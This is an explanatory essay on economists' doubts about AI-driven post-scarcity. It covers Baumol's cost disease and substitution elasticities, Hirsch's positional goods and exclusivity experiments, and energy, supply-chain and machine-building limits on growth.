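# Economic critiques of AI post-scarcity: positional goods, Baumol's cost disease and physical limits

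## The promise of AI abundance and the theory of Baumol's cost disease

Post-scarcity is a state in which goods are so plentiful that nobody has to go without or choose between them. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but several heads of AI companies now use it to argue for the technology. Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and humanoid robots, has predicted a future with "no scarcity". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, speaks of "radical abundance". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put possible economic growth at 10 to 15 percent a year.

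Most economists who doubt the promise of AI abundance do not doubt the technology itself. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, for example, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it quite possible that growth will speed up, but he still expects bottlenecks to hold back most of the gains for a long time. The disagreement is about what happens to prices, incomes and spending once machines do some things almost for free.

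The promise of abundance conflates low unit prices, high average income and the end of scarcity, but one can occur without the others. Computing is already cheap per unit, and a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Yet people have not become 100 million times more productive, and US income per person kept growing at the 2 percent a year it has averaged for 150 years. High income can also occur without the end of scarcity. If everyone became ten times richer, they would still have to outbid one another for the same seafront houses. These houses are positional goods, because their supply is fixed and access to them depends on a person's income rank.

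These claims imply very different rates of growth. At 2 percent a year, income doubles in 35 years. Doubling it in 15 years takes 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise in 15 years takes 16.6 percent. Amodei's range of 10 to 15 percent lies between the two and would multiply output by 4.2 to 8.1 over 15 years. Economists usually keep the term "explosive growth" for faster rates, around 30 percent a year or more. An economy eight times larger would be extraordinary, but people in it would still have limited budgets.

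Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Its growth is the growth of output minus the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose output and capital both grow 3 percent a year, labour grows 1 percent, and capital earns 35 percent of income and labour 65 percent. TFP then grows by 3 − 1.05 − 0.65, or 1.3 percent a year.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input or good can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two things people use when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At σ = 0, people use them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1, the change in quantities exactly offsets the change in price, so each good keeps its share of spending. When σ is below 1, both goods are essential. If one gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but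 not enough to offset the fall in price, so its share of spending shrinks.

### Baumol's two sectors

Critics of abundance rely most on a theory that is about 60 years old. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen developed the basic idea in a study of the performing arts. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) turned it into a model of the whole economy and used it to explain, among other things, why municipal budgets kept rising under reforming mayors who had expected to find waste and could not. He attributed the rise to the kind of work that cities pay for. In manufacturing, labour is only a means, and the buyer of an air conditioner does not care how many hours went into it, whereas in teaching or live music the labour is itself the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and any attempt to reduce that time would concern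 the audience.

Baumol's model has one sector in which output per hour never changes and another in which it grows at a constant rate. Workers can move between the two, so wages in both rise in step with productivity in the fast sector. In the fast sector, the fall in hours per unit offsets the higher wage, so unit cost stays level. In the slow sector, hours per unit don't fall, so unit cost rises without limit, even if the sector is well managed. The cost disease is this rise in the relative cost of work whose productivity grows slowly, caused by productivity growth elsewhere.

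The outcome depends on demand. If customers can do without the slow sector's product, they gradually stop buying it; Baumol's examples are stately homes and hand-worked furniture. If they insist on it, as with schooling, the sector employs a growing share of the workforce.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers are split evenly between making goods and giving care, and each produces one unit. People want goods and care in equal amounts, so they consume 50 units of each. If productivity in goods rose tenfold and no one changed jobs, there would be 500 units of goods but only 50 of care, and 450 units of goods would go unused. Workers would therefore move into care until about nine made 91 units of goods and the other 91 gave 91 units of care. Output would rise 1.82-fold. A hundredfold rise in goods productivity would raise it 1.98-fold. With infinite productivity in goods, all 100 workers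 could give care, but output would only double.

Growth therefore slows over time. In Baumol's model, if people keep the two outputs in constant proportion, total output grows at r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where t is time and K is the starting ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers (here 1). If the tenfold improvement takes 15 years, growth falls from 7.7 percent a year to 1.4 percent, even though productivity in the goods factories rises at the same rate throughout.

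Baumol's mechanism has held up better than his classification of sectors. He put retailing among the activities that could not keep raising their productivity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that total factor productivity in US retail grew 1.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, faster than the 1.2 percent for private business as a whole since 1950. Baumol also conceded that recordings and broadcasts had become close substitutes for live performance. His theory describes what happens if productivity in care work keeps growing slowly. Theory alone cannot rule out a robot that could take over the night shift in a nursing home, which would move that work into the sector where productivity keeps rising.

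### What an unlimited input is worth

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. For the general one, suppose output Y combines inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights a₁, a₂ and a constant σ below one:

Y = (a₁x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂x₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ below one, the exponent on each input is negative, so the term for an input that grows without limit shrinks to zero. Each term's fraction of the sum equals that input's share of income. If an input with share s becomes unlimited while the others stay put, the sum therefore falls to (1 − s) of its old value, and output is larger by a factor of

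(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

which is finite as long as s is less than one. An essential task that improves slowly, and so limits the output of the whole process, is what Jones calls a weak link.

In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones considered the effect of infinite software. Because software makes up 2 percent of GDP, Americans would be only 2 percent richer. In the version of the essay published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor.

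No single value of σ yields both the 19 percent gain from unlimited cognitive labour and the 2 percent gain from free software. The formula gives 19 percent at σ = 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's blog reply to Jones, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), attributes to Jones's model. At that value, free software would add only half a percent to GDP. A 2 percent gain from software requires σ = 0.5, at which unlimited cognitive labour would double GDP.

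| σ | Free software (2% of inputs) | Unlimited cognitive labour (50% of inputs) | Same, if the freed inputs double all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.7 | 1.05 times | 5.0 times | 10.1 times |

The value of σ is far from settled, even within Jones's own recent work. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline. Korinek, Jones and colleagues use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (September 2026), and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the gain in the same thought experiment from 19 percent to 100 percent.

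The last column of the table changes another assumption that matters at least as much, which is that all other inputs stay fixed. Under that assumption, the 19 percent gain leaves out anything that people might produce after AI takes over their desk work. In the example of goods and care, the whole gain came from workers who moved; had the care workforce stayed at 50, free goods would have added nothing. The last column shows the opposite extreme, in which the freed inputs double everything that goes into the remaining tasks. The real gain would be smaller, since an unemployed accountant lacks an electrician's skills and equipment. The gap between 1.19 and 2.4 therefore reflects different assumptions about retraining, which have little to do with what AI can do.

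There is decent evidence that σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti cite many studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Most find values below one, and a meta-analysis puts the mean at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as an upper bound on σ, because a firm facing expensive labour can also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks themselves are. They also note that computers earned about 4.3 percent of US private business income in the late 1990s. That share has since dropped to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously and its price has fallen sharply. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have risen. This is good evidence about machines that do a limited set of tasks, but weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly all of them, which nobody has yet observed.

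### When the last task goes

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies Baumol's idea to tasks rather than sectors. In its model, machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below one, meaning that one task cannot easily replace another. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, but accumulating more machines lowers that share by making their output cheaper. In one simulation, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year, so the automated share approaches 100 percent. Capital's share of income still levels off at about a third, and growth stays steady. Labour keeps the rest because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

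Research works the same way in the model. As long as some step in finding new ideas needs a human researcher, a one-time jump in research automation normally raises the level of output without changing the long-run growth rate.

All of this depends on the automated portion never quite reaching 100 percent. Once machines can do every task in production, output is simply the stock of machines multiplied by the level of technology, and an economy can reinvest part of its output in more machines. It could never do that with workers. Labour was the one input that saving could not multiply, and it has dropped out, so growth accelerates as technology improves. If machines also do all the research, more output means more machines, more machines mean more ideas, and more ideas mean more output. On paper income then becomes infinite at a finite date. (If σ were exactly one, even partial automation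 could produce this result, provided it went far enough, which is why so much hangs on σ.)

No economy will reach infinity, and the equations leave out land and energy, but they do show that human labour would stop limiting growth. Bayesian Investor makes this point central to the case against Jones, arguing that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer people, that general-purpose robots will arrive around 2030, and that the limits after that will be things like energy. The post is right that the limit would move from labour to things like energy, but I think it dismisses σ too quickly, because the same formula applies when energy is the weak link. Unlike a shortage of human labour, however, an energy shortage can be eased by building more power plants.

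In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) raises a different objection to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which a single stock of ideas improves productivity on every task in a set pattern. Coey argues that in practice inventors would target bottlenecks because that is where the money is. The incentive argument seems right, though high prices have drawn inventors to teaching and nursing for decades with modest results. Whether AI changes their chances of success is an empirical question that historical data cannot answer.

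### Slow growth and rising living standards

Baumol's price effect only partly explains why rich countries spend so much on services. As people grow richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health care, schooling and travel, even when relative prices stay the same. In *Structural Change with Long-Run Income and Price Effects* (2021), Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimated both effects from household data for the United States and India and from postwar records of 39 countries. They attribute over 75 percent of the shifts between sectors to income effects.

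This finding weakens the critics' case less than one might expect. Aggregate growth is an average of growth in each sector, weighted by spending, so a shift in spending towards slow-growing services lowers it, whatever the reason for the shift. But a large care sector looks less like a problem if most of it exists because people wanted more care as they grew richer.

Coey (2025) imagines an economy that produces houses and computer code, with productivity rising only in code. If σ is below one, code becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls toward zero, and so does aggregate growth, even as the output of code grows rapidly. People in this economy may still be much better off than they were at the start, so the growth rate at the end of the process is a poor guide to how much they gained.

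In the example of the hundred workers, care became ten times as expensive relative to goods, yet people got 91 units of it, up from 50. An hour's wage still bought an hour of care and now bought ten times as many goods, so people could afford more of both. How much better off they can get depends on σ. If spending is split evenly at the start and workers are free to move, unlimited productivity in goods makes people at most twice as well off at σ = 0, four times at 0.5 and 32 times at 0.8. In all three cases, growth eventually falls toward zero.

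Coey's reply therefore shows that slow growth does not imply an unchanged world. It does not support the claim of "no scarcity", since people in all these economies still have to choose how much care to buy. It also relies on Baumol's assumption that wages everywhere keep up with productivity in the fast sector, which may not hold under AI. People whose pay lags behind face the higher price of care without the higher income. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, an article in *Intereconomics*, discusses this problem for poorer households.

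The economist Pascual Restrepo has modelled a more drastic version, which Fortune (2026) described. In his model, AI does all the work that growth requires, the economy expands by adding computing power, and wages no longer follow GDP. People still do live performance and similar work, because growth does not depend on it and replicating it with computers would be expensive. The cost disease would ease in such an economy, since rising wages made the horn quintet expensive. Tickets would become cheap for anyone who owned the computers, but a nurse would have to work as many hours as before to buy one.

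## Land, status and attention: Hirsch's argument and the surveys and experiments that bear on it

In the example of the hundred workers, care became expensive, but people still got more of it because workers moved out of the factories. More workers cannot, however, add another mile of coast beside a city. *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, part of Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), builds a theory of growth around such goods. People who have enough food, clothing and shelter start to want suburban homes, leisure land and superior jobs. Growth cannot supply these to everyone, so it becomes less and less effective at giving people what they want.

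Hirsch divided the economy into a material part and a positional part. The material economy covers physical goods and any service that machines can take over without a loss of quality, so its output per hour of labour can keep rising. The positional economy covers whatever is scarce in some absolute or social sense, or loses its appeal through crowding. The division owes much to a 1958 essay by the economist Roy Harrod, who asked whether growth could ever satisfy everyone. Harrod used "democratic wealth" for the satisfactions that everyone could have and "oligarchic wealth" for those that only a minority could ever have, such as a home in the choicest part of New York, an old masterpiece, or a mansion with the staff to run it. With AI, robots could staff a mansion for anyone who had the land for it, but they could not give everyone a home in the choicest part of New York.

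Hirsch never gave a succinct definition of a positional good. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs one from Hirsch's book: a scarce good whose supply can barely be increased, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. The limit may be physical, as with natural landscapes and paintings by the Old Masters, or social. Hirsch used the term "direct social scarcity" for goods such as status symbols, which people enjoy partly because others lack them, so a larger supply destroys the pleasure. He used "incidental social scarcity" for goods such as an "undiscovered" resort, which people enjoy for its own sake but which is no longer what they were looking for once thousands of others visit, even if the beach is as beautiful as before.

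Most economists now use "positional good" differently, following Robert Frank, to mean a good whose value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. Tyssedal suggests calling this a comparative good. A suit for a job interview is one example. Tailors can make any number of suits, but a good one helps less if every other candidate has a better one. Access to the seashore is the opposite case, because its supply is fixed but people value it for the sea itself. The two senses overlap at the top of any ranking, since only one house can be the best in town.

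Hirsch's argument therefore does not depend on envy. Suppose a thousand families want to live by the sea because they like swimming, and there is room for only a hundred. Nine hundred will be disappointed however rich they all become, even if none of them cares what the neighbours have.

### Crowding, auctions and longer screening

Hirsch described three things that can happen when too many people want a positional good. One is that crowding spoils it if nobody restricts access. For example, families move to the edge of a city for quiet and open country, but then others build beyond them and the first suburb loses much of what made it attractive. Each family's decision was sensible, but few of them would have chosen the combined result.

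Where property rights or zoning restrict access, the market works like an auction. Hirsch's example is leisure land, which goes to the people with the most money, so a general rise in incomes mostly raises its price. For leadership jobs, employers screen for more education as more applicants earn degrees, and candidates spend extra years and money to reach posts that once required less. A free AI tutor could teach all of these candidates more, but it would not add leadership posts.

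Hirsch called this competition a zero-sum game, in which one person can gain only at another's expense. Tyssedal points out that this is strictly true only if supply is fixed. If a suburb of a hundred houses can take five more without losing its character, five families can move in without displacing anyone. A new road can relieve congestion, and rewilding can create more nature. Competition can also be worse than zero-sum, as when all candidates study for two more years and end up ranked in the same order as before.

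### Cheap output and the price of land

Hirsch's auction suggests that if AI makes most things cheap, people will have more money left to bid for land, and rents will rise. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that this need not happen. In Song's model, people spend on an automated good, on a good in fixed supply, such as land, and on everything else. The total rent on the fixed good is

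rent = (β/γ)(M − qX)

where M is the economy's total resources, q is the unit price of the automated good, X is the quantity people buy, and β and γ are the weights people give to the fixed good and to everything else. Resources that do not go into automated goods, M − qX, are left for everything else. Song assumes preferences under which people always spend β/γ times as much on the fixed good as on everything else, and the formula follows.

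Rent thus depends on total spending on automated goods, which can rise even as their unit price falls. Suppose M is 100 and the two weights are equal. If spending on automated goods falls from 60 to 20, rent rises from 40 to 80. If people instead find so many uses for the cheaper goods that spending rises from 60 to 70, rent falls from 40 to 30.

The outcome depends on whether people buy more or less than twice as much when the price halves. For food, they bought less than twice as much, and its share of household budgets shrank. Computers' falling share of US business income also points towards higher rents. Even so, rents in the model have a ceiling. With equal weights, they cannot exceed 100 unless M grows. At 100, they would make up half of all income, since rent is also income for landowners.

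Higher rents don't necessarily push tenants out. Suppose the economy has 100 people with one unit of resources each, and half of them own all the land in equal shares. Everyone's spending on automated goods falls from 0.6 to 0.2, which leaves a tenant with 0.8 instead of 0.4. Rents double, so the tenant can occupy the same amount of land as before and buy twice as much of everything else. Landowners occupy three times as much land as tenants both before and after.

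Tenants lose land if their share of purchasing power falls. If automation also shifted half of each tenant's resources to the landowners, a tenant would have 0.3 left and could afford little more than a third of the land. In the model, falling wages therefore threaten tenants more than rising rents do.

Song also applies the model to computing power, which people often liken to land. If better technology gets more work out of a fixed stock of chips, and demand for that work does not grow, the chips stop being scarce. In Song's simulation, their rent falls from 64.28 to almost zero. If there is a hard limit on how much the chips can deliver, and people want more than that, the rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53. A fixed physical stock therefore earns a lasting scarcity rent only if people keep wanting more than it can provide.

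Song's model is theoretical, and its simulations use synthetic numbers. It also leaves out construction, migration and the effect of one person's purchases on another's satisfaction. It can show which way rents would move under given conditions, but it can't predict rents in a real city.

### What people choose and what they pay for

Hirsch's argument would be stronger if people also wanted status for its own sake, because no technology can put everyone ahead of everyone else. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested this in a survey of 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. Respondents chose between two worlds. In the first, they had twice as much as others. In the second, they had double that amount but less than everyone else. For income, 48 percent chose the first, according to Harvard Magazine, preferring to be poorer in absolute terms than to fall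 behind. But slightly more than half did not, and the choice was hypothetical.

The survey experiment *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005) found that most people care both about their own income and consumption and about how these compare with other people's. About 45 percent of the benefit of a higher income came from improving one's relative position. Absolute consumption mattered even for cars and housing, which economists usually regard as highly positional, and relative consumption mattered even for holidays and insurance. A critique of such surveys, *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, argues that the answers depend on how researchers structure the questions, and that people's actual choices show that they care about real income. One example would be a migrant who gives up a respected position at home for a higher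 real income and a lower rank abroad.

Experiments with real purchases avoid some of these problems. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) reports four studies, the first of which offered 118 people a custom T-shirt. Participants wrote down the most they would pay and got the shirt if a randomly drawn price was lower, so they had no reason to understate its value to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one to three people from buying. The median bid among the rest was $5, against $2.50 in sessions without exclusion. Imas and Madarász summarise the effect as a smaller increase, of nearly 50 percent.

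A later study with 446 online participants helps to explain why. When participants knew that the others wanted an art print at least as much as they did, their average bid rose from $3.67 to $4.35 as the number of people who might be shut out rose from one to three. When they knew that the others wanted it less, exclusion had no significant effect. People were paying to have something that others wanted and could not get. But only about half of the participants in the first group bid more as exclusion increased, and a fifth bid less.

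This preference gives companies a reason to create scarcity. In another study, Imas and Madarász asked 100 people to value a print if all of them could buy it and if 40 of them, chosen at random, could not. The median valuation was $4 without exclusion and $6 with it. At those valuations, a seller would earn more from 60 potential customers than from 100 if each print cost at least $2 to supply. If AI made copies almost free, excluding 40 percent of customers would no longer raise profit, but in their theoretical model a seller can always gain by excluding some smaller fraction.

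AI seems to weaken the appeal of exclusivity. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made art but only 21 percent to that of AI-generated art. Imas concludes that people see anything made with AI as reproducible, however many copies exist. The essay gives no sample size or margin of error. Columbia Business School reports that participants in a separate study by Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar valued art labelled as AI-generated 62 percent lower than art labelled as human-made. But Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, reports that Martin Abel and Reed Johnson found that many people who say they value human work seem unwilling to pay for it.

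It is hard to draw conclusions about a whole economy from experiments with T-shirts and prints. In the studies by Imas and Madarász, people were spending $10 or $15 that the experimenters had just given them. Paying an extra $2.50 for a shirt does not show how a household would divide a doubled income between a better address, more care and longer holidays. The exclusivity premium also depends on someone being excluded, so not everyone can enjoy it for the same good at once. And people who grow up with AI art may value it differently.

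### Human hours

AI also cannot increase the supply of human attention, because each person has only 24 hours a day. Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). His reasoning was that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it.

Suppose a town has 1,000 residents with three free hours each evening, or 3,000 hours between them. If they choose among ten films, each film gets an average of 300 hours of viewing. If AI raises the number of films to 10,000, the average falls to 18 minutes. Viewers gain from the wider choice, but film-makers compete for an audience that has not grown. AI can also save attention, for instance by reducing a hundred reports to one useful page, but it cannot give a popular singer time to talk to every fan.

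In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) imagine that everybody has a machine that can materialise any good, and most services, at no cost. Goods would then stop conferring status, since nobody could impress a neighbour with €870 Prada sneakers that the neighbour could have for free. But if people still wanted status, they would look for something that remained scarce, such as other people's time, in the form of hand-made shirts and personal service. Because ordinary goods would be worthless as payment, they would have to offer their own time in return, so work and markets would survive, and probably money too.

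The argument assumes that people would keep seeking status through consumption, when they could also seek it through sport or scholarship. It also requires that people can tell human work from a perfect copy. Alfano and Maffettone mention shirtmakers who embroider initials on machine-made shirts to make them look hand-made. Buyers would need reliable proof of origin, especially if the machine worked as well as the thought experiment assumes. Alfano and Maffettone also accept that the argument would fail if the machine could replicate human beings.

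Imas makes a similar prediction without the machine. As AI makes standard products cheap, spending would move to a "relational sector", in which the person providing a service is part of its value. Imas includes artists, teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers. Starbucks, for example, tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. In another essay, *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas argues that a flawless copy of the *Mona Lisa* would not lower the price of the original, and that people pay large sums for concerts although recordings are cheap. Imas does not claim that labour's share of income will not fall, and accepts that much of income may also go to land, energy and computing power.

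The evidence is better for some parts of this sector than for others. The experiments on exclusivity may explain why a collector wants a unique painting, but few of the patients who want a human nurse want one because other patients can't have one. If people keep paying for human nurses, it will be for other reasons, such as trust or companionship, which the bids for art prints do not measure.

In a comment on Imas's essay, a reader who is apparently the economist Philip Trammell objects that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero. This is probably because inventors kept creating new things to buy, and AI would speed this up. Imas answers that most households in the industrial era were still too poor to pay extra for the human element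 once a cheap machine-made version existed, and that this will change as incomes rise. The record on performers supports Trammell's objection. Imas's case rests more on education, care, hospitality and similar services, which employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, but no one knows yet whether their customers will insist on human workers once machines can do the job.

### More rankings and more good locations

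Status may be less scarce than the surveys imply, because people can create new rankings. A town with a choir, a chess club and a running club has three first places, and people with more free time could start more clubs. Each person can care most about the ranking they do well in. But a first place brings status only if other people notice it, and their attention is limited. New rankings also don't create more land for the families who want to live by the sea.

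Those families might benefit more from construction and transport. A twenty-storey building can put many households on a plot that once held one seafront house. If faster transport doubled the distance people could comfortably commute, it would quadruple the area within reach of a city centre. Cheap robot labour could help with both, but it would not change zoning laws, and enough new towers would spoil the quiet that some residents came for. The number of good locations could grow considerably, though the very best would remain scarce.

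Positional scarcity can also persist when everyone's needs are met. Hirsch was writing about societies in which growth had already met most people's basic needs. If AI provided everyone with a sound house, good food and medical care, families outbid for seafront homes could live comfortably inland. This would not be post-scarcity in the full sense, because people would still have to give something up for a better location. Land near work, family or a hospital is a harder case, because a tenant whose income falls behind can lose easy access to them, which matters much more than losing a sea view.

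## Energy, materials and machines: what physical accounts of production show

Most physical limits on growth are limits on how fast people can build, since power plants, mines and factories can be added in a way that seafront cannot. A few ceilings are absolute, such as the amount of sunlight that reaches the Earth, but economies would take decades or centuries to hit them. The supply of power plants, grid connections, mines and chip factories grows slowly, and shortages tend to last for years. Physical tasks that still need people could hold output back until robots can do them, and forecasts of when that will happen range from a few years to most of a century.

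### The energy ceiling

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 8,700 times as much. If energy use grows in step with output at a yearly rate g, it will equal the intercepted sunlight in ln(8,700)/ln(1 + g) years, which is about 400 years at 2.3 percent growth and about 35 years at 30 percent.

Practical ceilings are lower, since nobody would cover the whole planet with solar panels. If people could use only 1 percent of the sunlight, or 1,740 terawatts, they would reach the limit in just under 200 years at 2.3 percent annual growth and in 17 years at 30 percent. Nuclear power would not raise the limit much, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Waste heat at that level would add 3.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases that people have added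 so far.

Efficiency gains postpone the ceiling, but they help far more when growth is slow. If the energy needed per unit of output fell by 1 percent a year, the 400 years under slow growth would become about 715, while the 35 years under fast growth would become only 36. Output could grow forever on a fixed energy supply only if energy per unit kept falling towards zero. This is conceivable for films, since a better film needs no more electricity to watch, but impossible for aluminium, which takes about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne to smelt and has a minimum energy requirement set by chemistry.

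Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They put sunlight at 44,000 terawatts and energy use at 40 terawatts, which leaves room for 1,100-fold growth, and they note that built-up land covers only about 1.5 percent of the habitable surface. They conclude that land and energy would allow output to grow about a hundredfold even without gains in efficiency. That would take 17 or 18 years at a growth rate of 30 percent a year. Such limits must stop growth eventually, but Erdil and Besiroglu think they are unlikely to prevent explosive growth from starting.

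That judgement also depends on how much extra output more machines and AI workers would bring. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates only if doubling every input that investment can multiply raises output by at least 60 percent. They think today's economies are well above that threshold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that returns measured in today's economy may not hold once AI workers are plentiful, because each extra one would add less.

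### Free fuel and the power bill

In 1954, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". The fuel for nuclear power costs little per unit of electricity, but the plants are expensive to build, and customers also have to pay for the network that delivers the power.

Suppose a household pays $100 for electricity, of which $30 covers fuel, $30 covers power plants and $40 covers the network. Free fuel would cut the bill to $70. If robots also halved the cost of the plants and the network, it would fall to $35. Charging by use would still be useful, because the network can carry only so much power at once. If electricity were free on a cold winter evening, people might try to use more than the network could deliver, and the utility would have to ration it.

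Computing, too, would still cost money if electricity were free. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that electricity accounts for 3.8 percent of an AI data centre's revenue. At that share, free electricity would lower the price of computing by less than 4 percent. Most of that revenue goes on chips, buildings and other services.

### Turbines, transformers and memory chips

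Spending on AI has recently grown much faster than some of the industries that supply it. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (International Energy Agency, 2026) reports that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and will probably invest 75 percent more in 2026. The capacity of AI-specific data centres more than tripled in 18 months. Yet the agency's central projection for data-centre electricity use has barely changed since 2025. The agency expects use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3 percent of world demand, and says that bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely.

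Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts delays for turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and chip packaging on a scale that runs to six years. A new copper mine commonly takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production. Some American developers are building their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. To supply a data centre reliably, they need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site uses, and they must wait for the same turbines.

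More efficient AI has not reduced electricity demand so far. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, and AI-focused ones used 50 percent more. People used AI more often and took up video generation and AI agents, which can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text.

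These shortages are serious for AI companies but small for the world as a whole. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world electricity consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, so data centres used about 1.7 percent of it. High prices also encourage manufacturers to expand, and the IEA thinks demand from data centres could exceed its projections after 2030. A queue for turbines is therefore useful evidence about the next five years but very little help in predicting the next fifty.

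### How fast machines could build more machines

Binder asks how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work but every industry kept its present methods. The US government's input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others, and companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry uses. Together, the tables show how much steel, machinery and electricity it takes to make more of these same goods.

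With a single industry, the calculation is short:

g = (1 − a − d)/k

Here a is the material used up per dollar of output, d is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and k is the stock of buildings and equipment needed per dollar of annual output. If a is 0.40, d is 0.10 and k is 1, half of output is left over for expansion. The industry then grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in 1.4 years. Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries, looking for the mix of output that lets them all grow at the same rate while supplying one another's needs. John von Neumann worked out the mathematics in the 1930s. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to nearly 20 percent.

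The table shows how many years this economy would take to double. Each row keeps the costs of the rows above it.

| Cost included | Plants used as now | Plants staffed round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free and all output is reinvested | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Time for construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
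| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Robots add little to the doubling time because they are cheap compared with the work they replace. A $30,000 robot that does $30 of work an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. Consumption affects the doubling time much more. If people consumed as much as Binder assumes in the last row and plants ran as they do now, output would grow about 26 percent a year, slightly less than the usual threshold for explosive growth. By comparison, Erdil and Besiroglu put China's sustained growth during its catch-up at around 10 percent.

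Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that today's economy grows slowly mainly because it has no use for many more factories. People consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment only replaces what has worn out. A country that doubled its factories now would have nobody to staff the new ones. Robots would remove that constraint, so the economy could grow without new inventions.

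Better use of old inventions might speed up growth further. Manufacturers have spent decades buying machines to save labour, which makes little sense if labour is nearly free. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers to a 2017 mill with five. The older mill uses less equipment per tonne of steel, so it would be the better choice for an economy with plenty of robots. Binder estimates that output could double in four to eight months with such changes.

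### From today's economy to that one

No country has the mix of industries in Binder's calculation, and building it would take time. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this transition, using energy output as a rough measure of the economy's size. If half of output goes to investment and new capacity takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. By contrast, the IEA expects world electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*.

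Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise until new capacity arrives, because investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Households could therefore pay more for a car or a new roof in the early years of an industrial explosion.

The timetable rests on optimistic assumptions about institutions. In the third part, Binder assumes that AI eliminates all the time regulation takes, and leaves out the backlogs for turbines and transformers because they reflect the length of a queue, not the time needed to build the equipment. That is reasonable for an economy that has already adjusted. But during the adjustment, a power company with a three-year wait for a turbine has to wait those three years, however quickly the factory could assemble it.

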